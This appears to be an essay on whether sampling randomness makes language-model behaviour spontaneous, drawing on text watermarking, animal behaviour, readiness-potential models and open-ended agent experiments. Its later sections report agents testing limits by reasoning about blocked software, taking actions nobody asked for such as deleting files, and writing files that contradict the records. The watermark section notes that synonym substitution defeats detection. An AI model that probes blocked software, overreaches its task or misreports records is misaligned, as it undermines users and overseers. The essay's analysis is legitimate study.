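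*TextSeal* (2026) notes that the key and the preceding tokens make the sampling deterministic in Aaronson's scheme. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) concludes that, with a fixed key, the same prompt always leads to the same completion. Every user who asked for the cat's name in the same words would get the same name, but a person trying the prompt for the first time would find the name as hard to guess as before.

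The scheme also complicates the idea of injected noise, because the random-looking numbers now depend partly on the model's own words. A defender of sampled output might therefore call the noise internal, but it belongs to the model only in a very weak sense, since changing one word in the preceding text makes the function replace all the numbers with new ones unrelated to that word's meaning.

### SynthID-Text and the quality of marked text

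The version in commercial use keeps some ordinary randomness. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, which Google uses in its Gemini models. The software first draws several candidate tokens from the network's probabilities and enters them in a knockout tournament. The key and the last four tokens give every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1 for each round. The token with the higher score for that round wins each match, and the software breaks ties at random. The paper's illustration has eight candidates and three rounds, while most of its experiments used thirty rounds.

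A single round with two candidates shows how much the key improves prediction. If "grey" and "overcast" are equally likely, both candidates are "grey" a quarter of the time, both are "overcast" a quarter of the time, and they differ the other half. Suppose the key gives "grey" a 1 and "overcast" a 0. "Grey" then wins whenever the candidates differ, so it appears 75 percent of the time. With the scores reversed it appears 25 percent of the time, and with equal scores 50 percent. A reader who knows the model's probabilities but not the key has to average over these cases, and can guess the word correctly only half the time. A reader who knows both can guess correctly 75 percent of the time when the scores differ, and one who also knew the random draws would always be right.

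To find out whether users noticed the watermark, Dathathri and colleagues sent some of Gemini's real traffic to a watermarked model and compared about 20 million marked and unmarked responses. Thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01 percent and thumbs-down rates by 0.02 percent, both well within the range of chance. In a smaller test, raters compared marked and unmarked answers to 3,000 questions and found no significant difference in correctness, helpfulness or three other qualities.

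This is strong evidence about individual answers, but it would not show whether different users had started to receive more similar ones. The paper reports that the watermark does reduce variety between responses somewhat. When the same few tokens recur within a text, they produce the same numbers each time, which can cause loops, so SynthID-Text can switch the watermark off for a sequence it has already used. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* makes a less favorable claim about quality in its title. Some watermarks alter the model's probabilities to make detection easier, and Dathathri and colleagues accept that this reduces quality somewhat.

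Watermarking has since spread because of a European Union rule that providers must mark AI-generated text. New University's *New AI watermarks blur the line on who wrote what* (2026) reports that every Claude model launched since August 2, 2026 has carried a watermark, and that Anthropic added four older models in November, though only at the default sampling settings. OpenAI announced its own method, textGrain, in October. Both companies let only approved organizations, such as regulators and researchers, use their detectors. The criminologist Simon Cole told the newspaper that this could be a problem for people who are accused of using AI and cannot repeat the test.

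Watermarking is a problem for anyone who treats randomness as a mark of spontaneity. Readers who called a model spontaneous because its words seemed random would have to withdraw that claim on learning about the key, or say that the output was spontaneous for them and less so for the company. Neither makes sense if spontaneity depends on the process that produced the behavior, because that process is the same for every observer.

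### Chance, sensitivity and ignorance

Predictions fail for at least three different reasons, and more information helps with only some of them.

When an event is due to chance, even complete knowledge of the present would give only probabilities. On the usual understanding of quantum physics, a language model's output would involve chance if its sampler were connected to a radioactive source, like the radium in Turing's talk. A fly's behavior may also involve chance, because when a neuron is just short of firing, the random opening of a few molecular channels in its membrane can make it fire. Whether such an event is chance in the strictest sense is a question for physics, but no biologist could collect enough information to predict it.

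A forecaster who knows a system's rules but cannot measure its starting point exactly will make growing errors if the system amplifies small differences. If small differences in a worm's posture double every second or so, as the studies of chaos suggest, measuring the posture a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about ten seconds. Someone with a perfect copy of a language model's weights has a similar problem at temperature zero if their computer rounds numbers differently, because a near-tie between two tokens can eventually make the two copies' outputs diverge.

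Behavior is most often unpredictable because the observer doesn't know its causes. A dog goes to the door for no reason its owner can see, because it has heard a car that the owner hasn't. A chatbot starts giving much shorter answers because the developer has changed its hidden instructions. In such cases, learning one missing fact can let the observer predict the behavior reliably. The unknown seed of an ordinary sampler and the key of Aaronson's watermark are also missing facts of this kind.

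Most of what people call randomness in a language model is the user's ignorance, which has much more to do with the observer than with the system. Chance and sensitivity to small differences are properties of the system, as in the decay of radium and the weather, but neither settles whether the system's behavior began inside it.

### Unpredictable wording and predictable content

A forecaster may fail to predict one output and still predict a large collection of them very well. A guess of "Ash" is wrong in about 70 percent of conversations. But in 1,000 independent conversations the expected number of "Ash" answers is 300, with a standard deviation of

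√(1,000 × 0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 14.5

so the real number will fall between about 271 and 329 roughly 95 percent of the time. Insurers and casinos make their living from this kind of prediction. It takes no knowledge of any single draw.

Answers can also differ in wording but agree in content. In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking* (2026), Aaronson describes a typical output as one sample from a "cloud" of possible texts, nearly all about equally good. When a reader asked in the comments about criticism from the technology blogger John Gruber, Aaronson replied that people can't object that a watermarked document differs from the original, because only the cloud existed before sampling.

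A watermark needs open choices, so it gives a rough measure of how much freedom a text had. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the next word has to be "Mathematica", and Anthropic notes that the watermark has nothing to act on there. Lattimore shows how the required length grows as choices become more one-sided. If every step is a choice between two tokens with probabilities 1 − *β* and *β*, his method needs a number of tokens roughly proportional to

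1 / (*β*(1 − *β*))

apart from a slowly growing factor. Moving from a 50–50 choice to a 99–1 choice therefore requires about 25 times as much text.

Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, textGrain's detector found the watermark in about 80 percent of 200-token passages and 95 percent of 400-token passages on subjects such as psychology. Detection rates were much lower for mathematics, where wording is less flexible. Because the detector depends on the exact words, replacing a quarter of them with synonyms cut detection from about 92 percent to 17 percent, even though a reader would have learned much the same from either version.

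Anthropic describes the watermark as using low-stakes choices, such as "overcast" or "grey", but the method acts wherever several tokens are reasonably likely, including places where the choice affects content as well as wording. If an agent is about as likely to look up an order as to pass the case to a human, the same numbers that select between synonyms will determine how the customer's case is handled. Content is highly predictable when one conclusion dominates the possible responses, as in arithmetic, and much less predictable when several conclusions are likely.

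### Animals that benefit from being hard to predict

A prey animal's survival can depend on being unpredictable to one particular observer, its predator. In *Protean Defence by Prey Animals* (1970), Humphries and Driver called erratic escape behavior "protean", after the Greek god Proteus, who changed shape to avoid capture. When a fleeing animal zigzags or doubles back, a predator has trouble aiming at where the animal will be next.

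An animal that fled in a completely random direction would sometimes run straight to the predator. In *Cockroaches Keep Predators Guessing by Using Preferred Escape Trajectories* (2008), Domenici, Booth and colleagues found that individual cockroaches instead ran along one of several preferred paths, each at a fixed angle from the direction of the threat. A biologist who has recorded many escapes can predict the set of paths, but a predator facing a single escape still has to guess which one the cockroach will take.

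In some ways, a language model is more like the cockroach than the fly in its white drum. A threat triggers the cockroach's escape, and only the direction is uncertain. A prompt likewise triggers the model's answer and leaves some of the wording open. The uncertain direction doesn't make the cockroach's escape spontaneous, and a user's inability to guess "Pewter" is no better a reason to call the model's answer spontaneous.

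Researchers use the game of matching pennies to test this sort of unpredictability in the laboratory. Two players each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. A player who shows heads 60 percent of the time will lose 60 percent of rounds to an opponent who has noticed. The only safe strategy is to choose each side half the time, with no pattern in the order.

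In *Reinforcement Learning and Decision Making in Monkeys During a Competitive Game* (2004), Lee, Conroy and colleagues had monkeys play a version of this game against a computer. A monkey chose one of two targets by looking at it and got a reward only if the computer had chosen the same one. When the computer chose at random, the monkeys favored one target, which didn't reduce their rewards because any strategy wins half the time against a random opponent. When the computer searched the monkeys' past choices for patterns, their choices became less dependent on one another but still followed the computer's earlier choices. When the computer used the history of both players, most of this remaining bias disappeared.

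The monkeys became only as unpredictable as their opponent required. The researchers found that the remaining biases fitted a simple learning process, in which recent rewards make a choice more or less likely. The rats that faced a strong predictive competitor behaved somewhat differently, as they seemed to stop using what they knew about the game and choose at random. In both cases, though, losing made the animals harder to predict.

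A language model that makes up its own moves would probably be a weak player, because an opponent could exploit biases like those Van Koevering and Kleinberg found in models' made-up coin tosses. If a model switched sides on 60 percent of rounds, an opponent who always bet on a switch would win 60 percent of the rounds. If the model instead used a random number generator, no opponent without the seed could beat it more than half the time in the long run, but the model could not exploit a weak opponent either.

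Even if a language model playing a guessing game gave heads and tails exactly equal probabilities, its safety would depend on the opponent. If its software used Aaronson's watermark, almost no one could beat it, but an opponent who held the key and could see the preceding text could predict every move.

### Unpredictable dice and predictable rhythms

Whether a behavior counts as spontaneous depends on what kind of information predicts it. If a biologist can predict an animal's behavior from its surroundings, as Pavlov eventually could with his dogs' salivation, the behavior is probably a response. Being able to predict it from activity inside the animal, as with the zebrafish hindbrain, strengthens the case for an internal origin.

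The same comparison gives a mixed result for a language model. An observer who knows the network can predict how often each name will appear, but to predict a particular answer, the observer must also know the random draw, which the network does not produce.

A die is unpredictable without being spontaneous. Nobody at the table can tell which number will come up, because the result depends on tiny differences in the throw. But the die moves only because someone throws it.

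A behavior can be predictable and still be spontaneous in the strong sense. A hamster kept in constant darkness starts running on its wheel at nearly regular intervals of about 24 hours, with no sunrise to prompt it. The timing comes from a small cluster of brain cells called the suprachiasmatic nucleus, and the rhythm disappears if a surgeon destroys that cluster. Anyone who has watched the hamster for a week can predict roughly when it will next start running.

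## Initiative: who starts the activity

An internal clock explains when a hamster starts running, but not why it runs on a wheel or keeps going for hours. A clock also prompts a man to sweep his building's stairs every Saturday, but he keeps sweeping because he wants them clean. If his landlord had ordered him to do it, a neighbor would see the same sweeping at the same hour, but the landlord would have set its purpose.

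Whether a system shows initiative depends on what starts its activity, what sets the activity's aim, and what keeps it going. Chance can play a part in all three. Its role in starting an activity is the easiest to study, because an experimenter can tell people what to do and let them choose only when to start.

### How noise can decide when a person moves

The electrical potential over the brain's motor areas begins to drift a second or more before a person moves at a time of their own choosing. Kornhuber and Deecke discovered this "readiness potential" in 1965, and most researchers took it as a sign that the brain was preparing the movement. Benjamin Libet later reported that it began at least 300 milliseconds before people felt the urge to move. Many readers concluded that the brain decides to move before the person is aware of the decision.

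Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, proposed a different explanation. They used Libet's task, in which a participant watches a rotating clock dial for at least three seconds and then presses a button whenever they like, without planning the moment. In their model, a signal in the motor system rises and falls, and the person moves when it crosses a threshold. In each short time step the signal *x* changes by

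Δ*x* = *I* − *kx* + *cξ*

where *I* is a constant push toward the threshold, *k* is the fraction of the signal that leaks away, *ξ* is a random number that averages zero, and *c* sets the size of the noise.

Suppose *I* is 0.2 and *k* is 0.1. Without noise, the signal would level off at 2, because there the leak removes 0.2 per step, as much as the push adds. If the threshold is 2.5, the person moves only when a run of noise raises the signal by the remaining 0.5. With the values that best fitted the real participants, the push alone also never reached the threshold.

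This model explains the slow drift without assuming any planning. Researchers obtain the readiness potential by aligning many recordings at the moment of movement and averaging the signal before it. In the model, movement occurs when the signal crosses a threshold, so the signal is rising at the end of every recording they include. Similar rises that fell short of the threshold produced no movement, so they are left out of the average. The result looks like steady preparation, even if each trial contained only random ups and downs.

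Schurger and colleagues chose the model's settings to match how long participants waited, and the same settings reproduced the shape of the readiness potential. They also tested a new prediction with a second version of the task, in which a click at a random time told participants to press immediately. If the signal is always fluctuating, participants should respond faster when the click happens to come while the signal is near the threshold. The fastest responses did follow a drift that had begun well before the click, and this drift could not have been preparation for the click because participants could not predict when it would come.

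If the model is right, noise determined when each person pressed the button, but the experimenter had already decided that they would press it once per trial. Schurger and colleagues give the example of someone reading a newspaper with a cup of coffee within reach. Noise may explain why the reader picks up the cup at this moment and not half a second later, but the reader picks it up because they want coffee. They add that noise might also determine whether a reader who is both thirsty and hungry reaches for the coffee or a muffin. This is close to a sampler choosing between "Ash" and "Pewter" when the prompt has already made both names likely.

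### Objections to the accumulator model

Schurger and colleagues wrote that their study showed what the readiness potential could reflect but did not prove that it does. Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023), in *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, add that nobody has measured the fluctuations directly. They are part of the model, and the evidence for them is that the model's averages look like those from real brains.

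Bogler and colleagues also argue that people have exaggerated the role of noise. They simulated 10,000 trials with the published settings and added up what each part of the model had contributed by the time the signal crossed its threshold of about 0.3. The constant push had contributed 0.7 on average, much of which leaked away. The noise had contributed zero on average, because it raised the signal in short trials and lowered it in long ones. When they removed the push, the model no longer matched how long people waited.

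The claim about timing still holds, because the push is the same in every trial and all the differences in waiting time come from the noise. But the push matters for initiative. It represents the demand to move, which in this experiment came from the experimenter's instructions, and it contributed more to the movement than the noise did.

A rival model has no noise during the wait. It draws a starting level and a rate of climb at random when the trial begins, and the signal then rises in a straight line. If the threshold is 6,000, a signal that starts at 2,000 and climbs 400 a second reaches it after ten seconds. Bogler and colleagues show that such a model fits the waiting times and the readiness potential about as well as the noise model, and that it also predicts the faster responses to clicks. Whether chance acts throughout the wait or only before it starts matters for arguments about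 when the brain decides, though in both models chance sets only the timing.

Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time, and Waiting Time*, replaced the accumulator's independent random numbers with noise that drifts slowly, as real brain activity does. Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018), in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, had people wait for a visual target. In some blocks participants could skip the wait whenever they chose, and in others a signal told them when to skip. Brain activity became more similar across trials before the self-chosen skips, and the accumulator could reproduce this only if its noise also shrank beforehand. At least some self-initiated actions may therefore follow a more orderly process than a chance threshold crossing.

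### Rats that decide when to stop waiting

The participants in these experiments moved because someone had asked them to, whereas rats that work for water have their own motive. In *Distinct Sources of Deterministic and Stochastic Components of Action Timing Decisions*, Murakami, Shteingart and colleagues (2017) trained 33 rats to hold their snouts in a port. After 0.4 seconds, a tone signaled that a small drink was available at a neighboring port. A second tone, after a random delay, signaled a large drink. The rats could leave at any time, and on 59 percent of trials they left between the two tones, with no signal to give up at that moment.

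The researchers used each rat's recent history to predict how long it would wait. Rats waited longer if they had waited longer or earned more water on previous trials. These factors accounted for about 11 percent of the variation in waiting time, and the researchers called the rest stochastic.

They then recorded from neurons in two regions at the front of the brain. In the medial prefrontal cortex, some neurons tracked the rat's predictable tendency to wait and maintained that signal from one trial to the next. Recordings from this region showed no sign of how long the rat would actually wait on a given trial. Neurons in the secondary motor cortex reflected both the tendency and the unpredictable part of the waiting time. Murakami and colleagues infer that one network holds a slowly changing bias and another turns it into a particular moment of action, adding variation in the process. Similarly,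 a language model's network computes probabilities for the next token, and its sampler picks one at random according to those probabilities.

Silencing the medial prefrontal cortex made all five rats tested wait less. Silencing the secondary motor cortex changed most rats' waiting times, but some waited longer and others waited less.

"Stochastic" here means everything the regression failed to predict. Murakami and colleagues acknowledge that some of this variation may have causes they did not observe, so 89 percent is an upper limit on the role of chance in this experiment. The evidence for where the variation arises is stronger than the evidence that it is random. Researchers also disagree about when it arises. Bogler and colleagues examined an earlier study of the same task by Murakami's group and found that activity predicting waiting time appeared mostly around or before the start of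 the trial. A process that accumulates noise throughout the wait should produce the opposite pattern. *Neural mechanisms underlying the temporal organization of naturalistic animal behavior* offers a third account, in which groups of neurons in the secondary motor cortex jump at random between stable states whose durations add up to the wait.

Some evidence suggests a similar split in people. *Human decisions about when to act originate within a basal forebrain–nigral circuit* found that activity in the basal forebrain, a region deep in the front of the brain, tracked the part of people's timing that could be predicted from their circumstances.

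Thirst and training give the rat its aim, and the unexplained variation affects when it gives up. The rat also starts each trial itself by poking its nose into the port.

### Who starts a language model

When a user asks for a cat's name, the request both starts the model and sets its aim. The model has a little more influence over how long the activity lasts, because the software keeps running the model until it produces a token that marks the end of the answer or the software reaches a limit.

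A scheduled call to a model runs without anyone present to start it. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) mentions OpenAI's Scheduled Tasks, a feature that runs agent jobs on flexible schedules. When a user schedules a news summary for seven every morning, the user chooses both the hour and the job, though the summary may look like initiative to a colleague who doesn't know about the schedule.

*GenericAgent* (2026) describes a less obvious trigger, the user's absence. Its software started an overnight session after detecting that the user had been away for more than 30 minutes. Nobody gave the agent a specific task, and it chose from built-in inspection and self-improvement routines that someone else had written. A preset policy ruled out payments, publishing and destructive changes. The session had an external trigger, although a user who came back to find new tools on the computer might well call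 them spontaneous.

In an agent loop, a person's request normally starts the work and sets its overall aim. The model chooses the steps along the way, such as which file to open, and the loop program keeps calling it until it reports that it has finished. Developers can also let the model set the aim. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes a loop that takes in the user's prompts and feedback but has the agent set its own task. The agent still invents a task because the developers built the loop to prompt it for one.

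O'Connor (2026), in *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents*, removes the fixed loop. The model's output is itself a program, and that program can call the model again. He defines the basic step as

self-call(*prefix*) := eval(complete(*prefix*))

The model continues a piece of text, and the computer runs the continuation as a program. If the program calls the model again, the cycle repeats with the text the program passes on; otherwise, the activity ends. An ordinary loop would call the model again by default, but here every further call has to appear in something the model wrote.

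In programs of this kind, the text for the second call usually contains the program from the first, so running all of it would repeat the old self-call forever. To prevent this, O'Connor designed a programming language in which only the last expression can have outside effects. Earlier expressions remain as text for the model to read.

O'Connor tested six recent models, none of them trained for this arrangement, on 32 command-line tasks. Each model solved at least 12. They mainly used their freedom to decide which text to keep and to group several actions together. They rarely wrote elaborate sequences of calls to themselves, though they often could when asked, so being able to direct a long activity evidently doesn't mean that a model will start one unasked. When O'Connor asked GPT-5.4 to run a sealed-bid auction among copies of itself, it succeeded in all eight attempts. It also succeeded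 in seven of eight games of twenty questions and four of eight games of telephone, in which each copy rephrases a sentence and passes it on.

Sampling can affect how long such an activity lasts. If the network gives a 5 percent probability on each turn to ending the program without another self-call, the activity will last 20 turns on average, and the random draws determine whether a particular run ends after 3 turns or 60. Noise has the same limited role in the accumulator model, except that there it affects starting instead of stopping.

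| Arrangement | What starts the activity | What sets its aim | What keeps it going |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | A user's prompt | The prompt | The software, until the model marks the end of its answer |
| Scheduled call | A clock or another preset condition | A stored instruction, or the model's choice from a list of routines | The software, as in a single call or a loop |
| Agent loop | Usually a user's request | The request, with intermediate steps chosen by the model | The loop program, until the model finishes or reaches a limit |
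| Self-programmed execution | A first program that somebody else runs | The prompt in that program | Calls that the model writes and outside software carries out |

O'Connor points out that an engineer could have written any of the model's programs in advance, so the difference is who wrote them. By that measure, self-programmed execution gives the model more control over how the activity continues than the other three do. But the model still doesn't start the activity, because somebody has to run the first program.

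### Agents told to do what they want

If nobody names a task, a model has to choose its own aim. To study this, Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, built an agent loop and ran each of six models three times, for ten cycles per run. After each cycle, the software called the model again with its full history, including a private note the model had written to itself. The agent could save and search memories and send messages to a human operator, who usually wrote only in reply.

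The agents settled into three kinds of activity. In seven runs they invented a project and worked on it. One running OpenAI's o3 read up on ant colonies, proposed an algorithm in which simulated ants also leave a warning scent, and wrote a program to test it. It had no way to run the program, so it worked through the code in text and found four mistakes. In four runs the agents experimented on themselves. One running Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that it would start the next cycle by messaging the operator, but it consulted its memories instead and wrote about why the prediction had failed. In the other seven runs the agents wrote philosophy about their own nature. One running Claude Opus 4.1 moved from the ship of Theseus, a puzzle about whether a ship remains the same after all its planks are replaced, to theories of consciousness.

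| Model | Temperature requested | First run | Second run | Third run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | Project | Project | Project |
| o3 | 0.1 | Project | Project | Project |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.2 | Philosophy | Philosophy | Philosophy |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.2 | Philosophy | Self-experiment | Self-experiment |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.15 | Philosophy | Self-experiment | Philosophy |
| Grok 4 | 0 | Philosophy | Self-experiment | Project |

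Three of the six models each kept to one pattern in every run. If the pattern for each run had been picked at random, with equal chances for all three patterns, three or more models would have been this consistent only about 2 percent of the time. The patterns therefore seem to depend on the model. Szeider attributes them to training and does not claim that the agents were conscious. He also had all six models rate every history on a ten-point scale of conscious experience. Their ratings correlated only weakly (0.23), and the same history could score 1 from one model and 9 from another.

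Variety did not increase with temperature. Grok produced all three patterns at temperature zero, while GPT-5 produced only one at the same setting and Claude Opus only one at 0.2. However, three runs are too few to show that Grok varies more than the others. A model that picked one of the three patterns at random each time would show all three in about 22 percent of cases.

The temperatures are also uncertain. Szeider accessed the models through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to other companies' systems, and the listed temperatures are the ones he requested. If a provider doesn't accept a temperature setting, its model may run at another value, so the true temperatures could have been higher for some models. Even if a model did run at zero, its text could vary, so two runs could still end up with different projects.

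The experiment is better evidence about the agents' aims than about whether they would start or continue activity on their own. The instructions included the line "You have no external task and can do what you want", but they also described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration", with the requirement "you must proactively choose what to explore". An agent that did nothing would have disobeyed them. The loop called the model again after every cycle, so no agent had to keep itself running.

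The operator also had some influence on the agents' aims. He told the Gemini agent that the purpose was to see "what emerges" when an agent has freedom to investigate. After he challenged the Opus agent's use of a mathematical theorem, it turned to more scientific theories, and his remark that he was mortal led it to write about finitude. The agents' tools may also partly explain their focus on philosophy, because an agent that can only write notes and send messages can take on fewer practical projects.

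Szeider's agents showed limited initiative. They set aims involving ants and the ship of Theseus, which the instructions did not mention, but they did so within an activity that someone else had started and kept running. A skeptic could say that "do what you want" is just another prompt and a project about ants is just another answer. But a child whose parent says "go and play" is also following an instruction, and the game can still be the child's own idea.

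### What agents do with less encouragement

Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, ran a much larger experiment with a less demanding prompt. They placed agents in folders of records from four imaginary public services, such as a city dividing up a budget and a hospital planning its staffing. The folders contained unfinished work, including reviews awaiting a decision and gaps in the data. No new files arrived and no colleague replied, so nothing changed unless the agent changed it. For an agent with something to work on, this is the nearest equivalent to the fly's white drum.

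In each run, one of ten models received one of three open-ended prompts, such as "Do what you want" or "You have no assigned task." Each combination of model, prompt and folder had 15 runs of up to 50 turns at temperature 0.7. The agents looked at the records in 97 percent of these runs but wrote a file or set themselves a task in only 19 percent. In 80 percent, they wrote nothing and continued to the turn limit, spending much of that time rereading the same files. When explicitly asked to summarize the folder, they produced something in 86 percent of runs.

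A prompt closer to ordinary office speech hardly helped. When Kozachek and Srivastava told the agents to look at the files and see what needed doing, nine of the models mentioned at least one unfinished task in 59 percent of runs but worked on one in only 3 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had replaced an older model for this test, worked on one in 87 percent of its runs, but in 35 percent it also wrote a file that contradicted the records.

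These results look very different from Szeider's, in which every agent found something to do. The models were mostly different, and Szeider's prompt required activity. The studies also used different measures, so an agent that filled 50 turns with reflections on identity would count as philosophical in Szeider's experiment and idle in this one. Both studies included Claude Sonnet 4. In Szeider's loop, it wrote about itself and ran experiments on itself for ten cycles. In the folders, where agents could end the session, it typically read each file once, wrote a summary and stopped. The loop probably kept it going in Szeider's experiment.

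Smaller reports have mixed results. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) put agents in three environments without a task and gave them 100 steps to explore. Open models explored little, and rewarding one of them for completing tasks reduced its average coverage of the environments from 28.5 to 18.8 percent. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) reports that an agent called Eko developed something like play although nobody had prompted it to play or invent tasks.

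Instructions can also suppress initiative. *OpenLife* (2026) followed six agents on the chat service Discord and separated their replies to people and other agents from messages they sent without an incoming message. The software's default instructions told agents they had "no independent goals", and agents running on those defaults tended to stay silent when idle. Over several weeks, the six agents' self-directed writing became easier to tell apart, while their conversation remained similar. An agent's choice of topic seems to have depended increasingly on its own past, though a program still had to call the model each time.

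### Actions that nobody requested

An agent with a definite task may also do something extra on some runs but not others. For example, an agent whose job is to fix one fault in a program might, in some runs, also reorganize an unrelated folder. If the runs started from identical conditions and differed only in their random draws, the sampler may seem to have caused the extra action.

The sampler does explain why it happened on the fourth run and not the fifth. It doesn't explain how often it happens. If the job takes 50 steps and the network gives the extra action a probability of 0.5 percent at each step, the chance that it occurs at least once is

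1 − 0.995<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.22

An action with a 2 percent probability at each step has about a 64 percent chance of occurring at least once in 50 steps. If the probability is zero, sampling can never produce the action. Training shapes how likely the network is to take the action in a given context, and the random draws determine the runs in which it appears.

That disposition differs widely between models in Kozachek and Srivastava's results. Each model had 180 open-ended runs with the same prompts and temperature. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a file or set itself a task in 58 of them, Google's Gemma-3-12B in none, and the Swiss model Apertus-8B in 162. Much of what Apertus wrote was filler, such as a file containing a standard greeting. Different seeds would have changed which of Claude's runs were productive, but the total would probably have stayed within about a dozen of 58.

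The environment also affected how often agents tested its limits, which they did mostly by reasoning about software that the experimenters had blocked. They did this 0.34 times per run in folders with records to read and 0.87 times per run in an almost empty environment. The sampler was the same in both, so the difference came from what the agents had in their context.

Greedy decoding would not remove such a disposition. An action with a probability of 0.5 percent would disappear from the runs, but the network would still assign it the same probability. In a slightly different context, the action might be the most probable one, and the agent would then perform it every time.

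An agent can do something unrequested without adopting a new aim. If an agent asked to repair a program deletes old files because the disk is too full to save the repair, it is still pursuing the user's aim, even if the user would object to the method. If it starts writing a history of the project, it has set an aim of its own. Writing the history shows more initiative, although deleting the files may do more damage.

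### Separating sampling from initiative

An experimenter can change the randomness of an agent without changing its initiative. Suppose she tells one of the agents in the folders "Do what you want," and it compares the city's budget proposals. When she runs it again with the same seed, files and arithmetic, it makes the same comparison, word for word. She could have predicted the second run completely, but the agent still set the aim both times, because nobody had named that job.

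She can also keep the randomness and remove the initiative by asking for a cat's name at an ordinary temperature. The table shows the four combinations. "Initiative" here means only setting an aim, since a program outside the model starts the model running in every case.

| | Initiative | No initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled | An agent told to do what it wants chooses its own project, with new random draws on each run | A model names a grey cat on request, and the name varies between runs |
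| Deterministic | The same agent chooses the same project again when the seed, files and arithmetic are fixed | A model names the cat on request with greedy decoding and fixed arithmetic, and always gives the same name |
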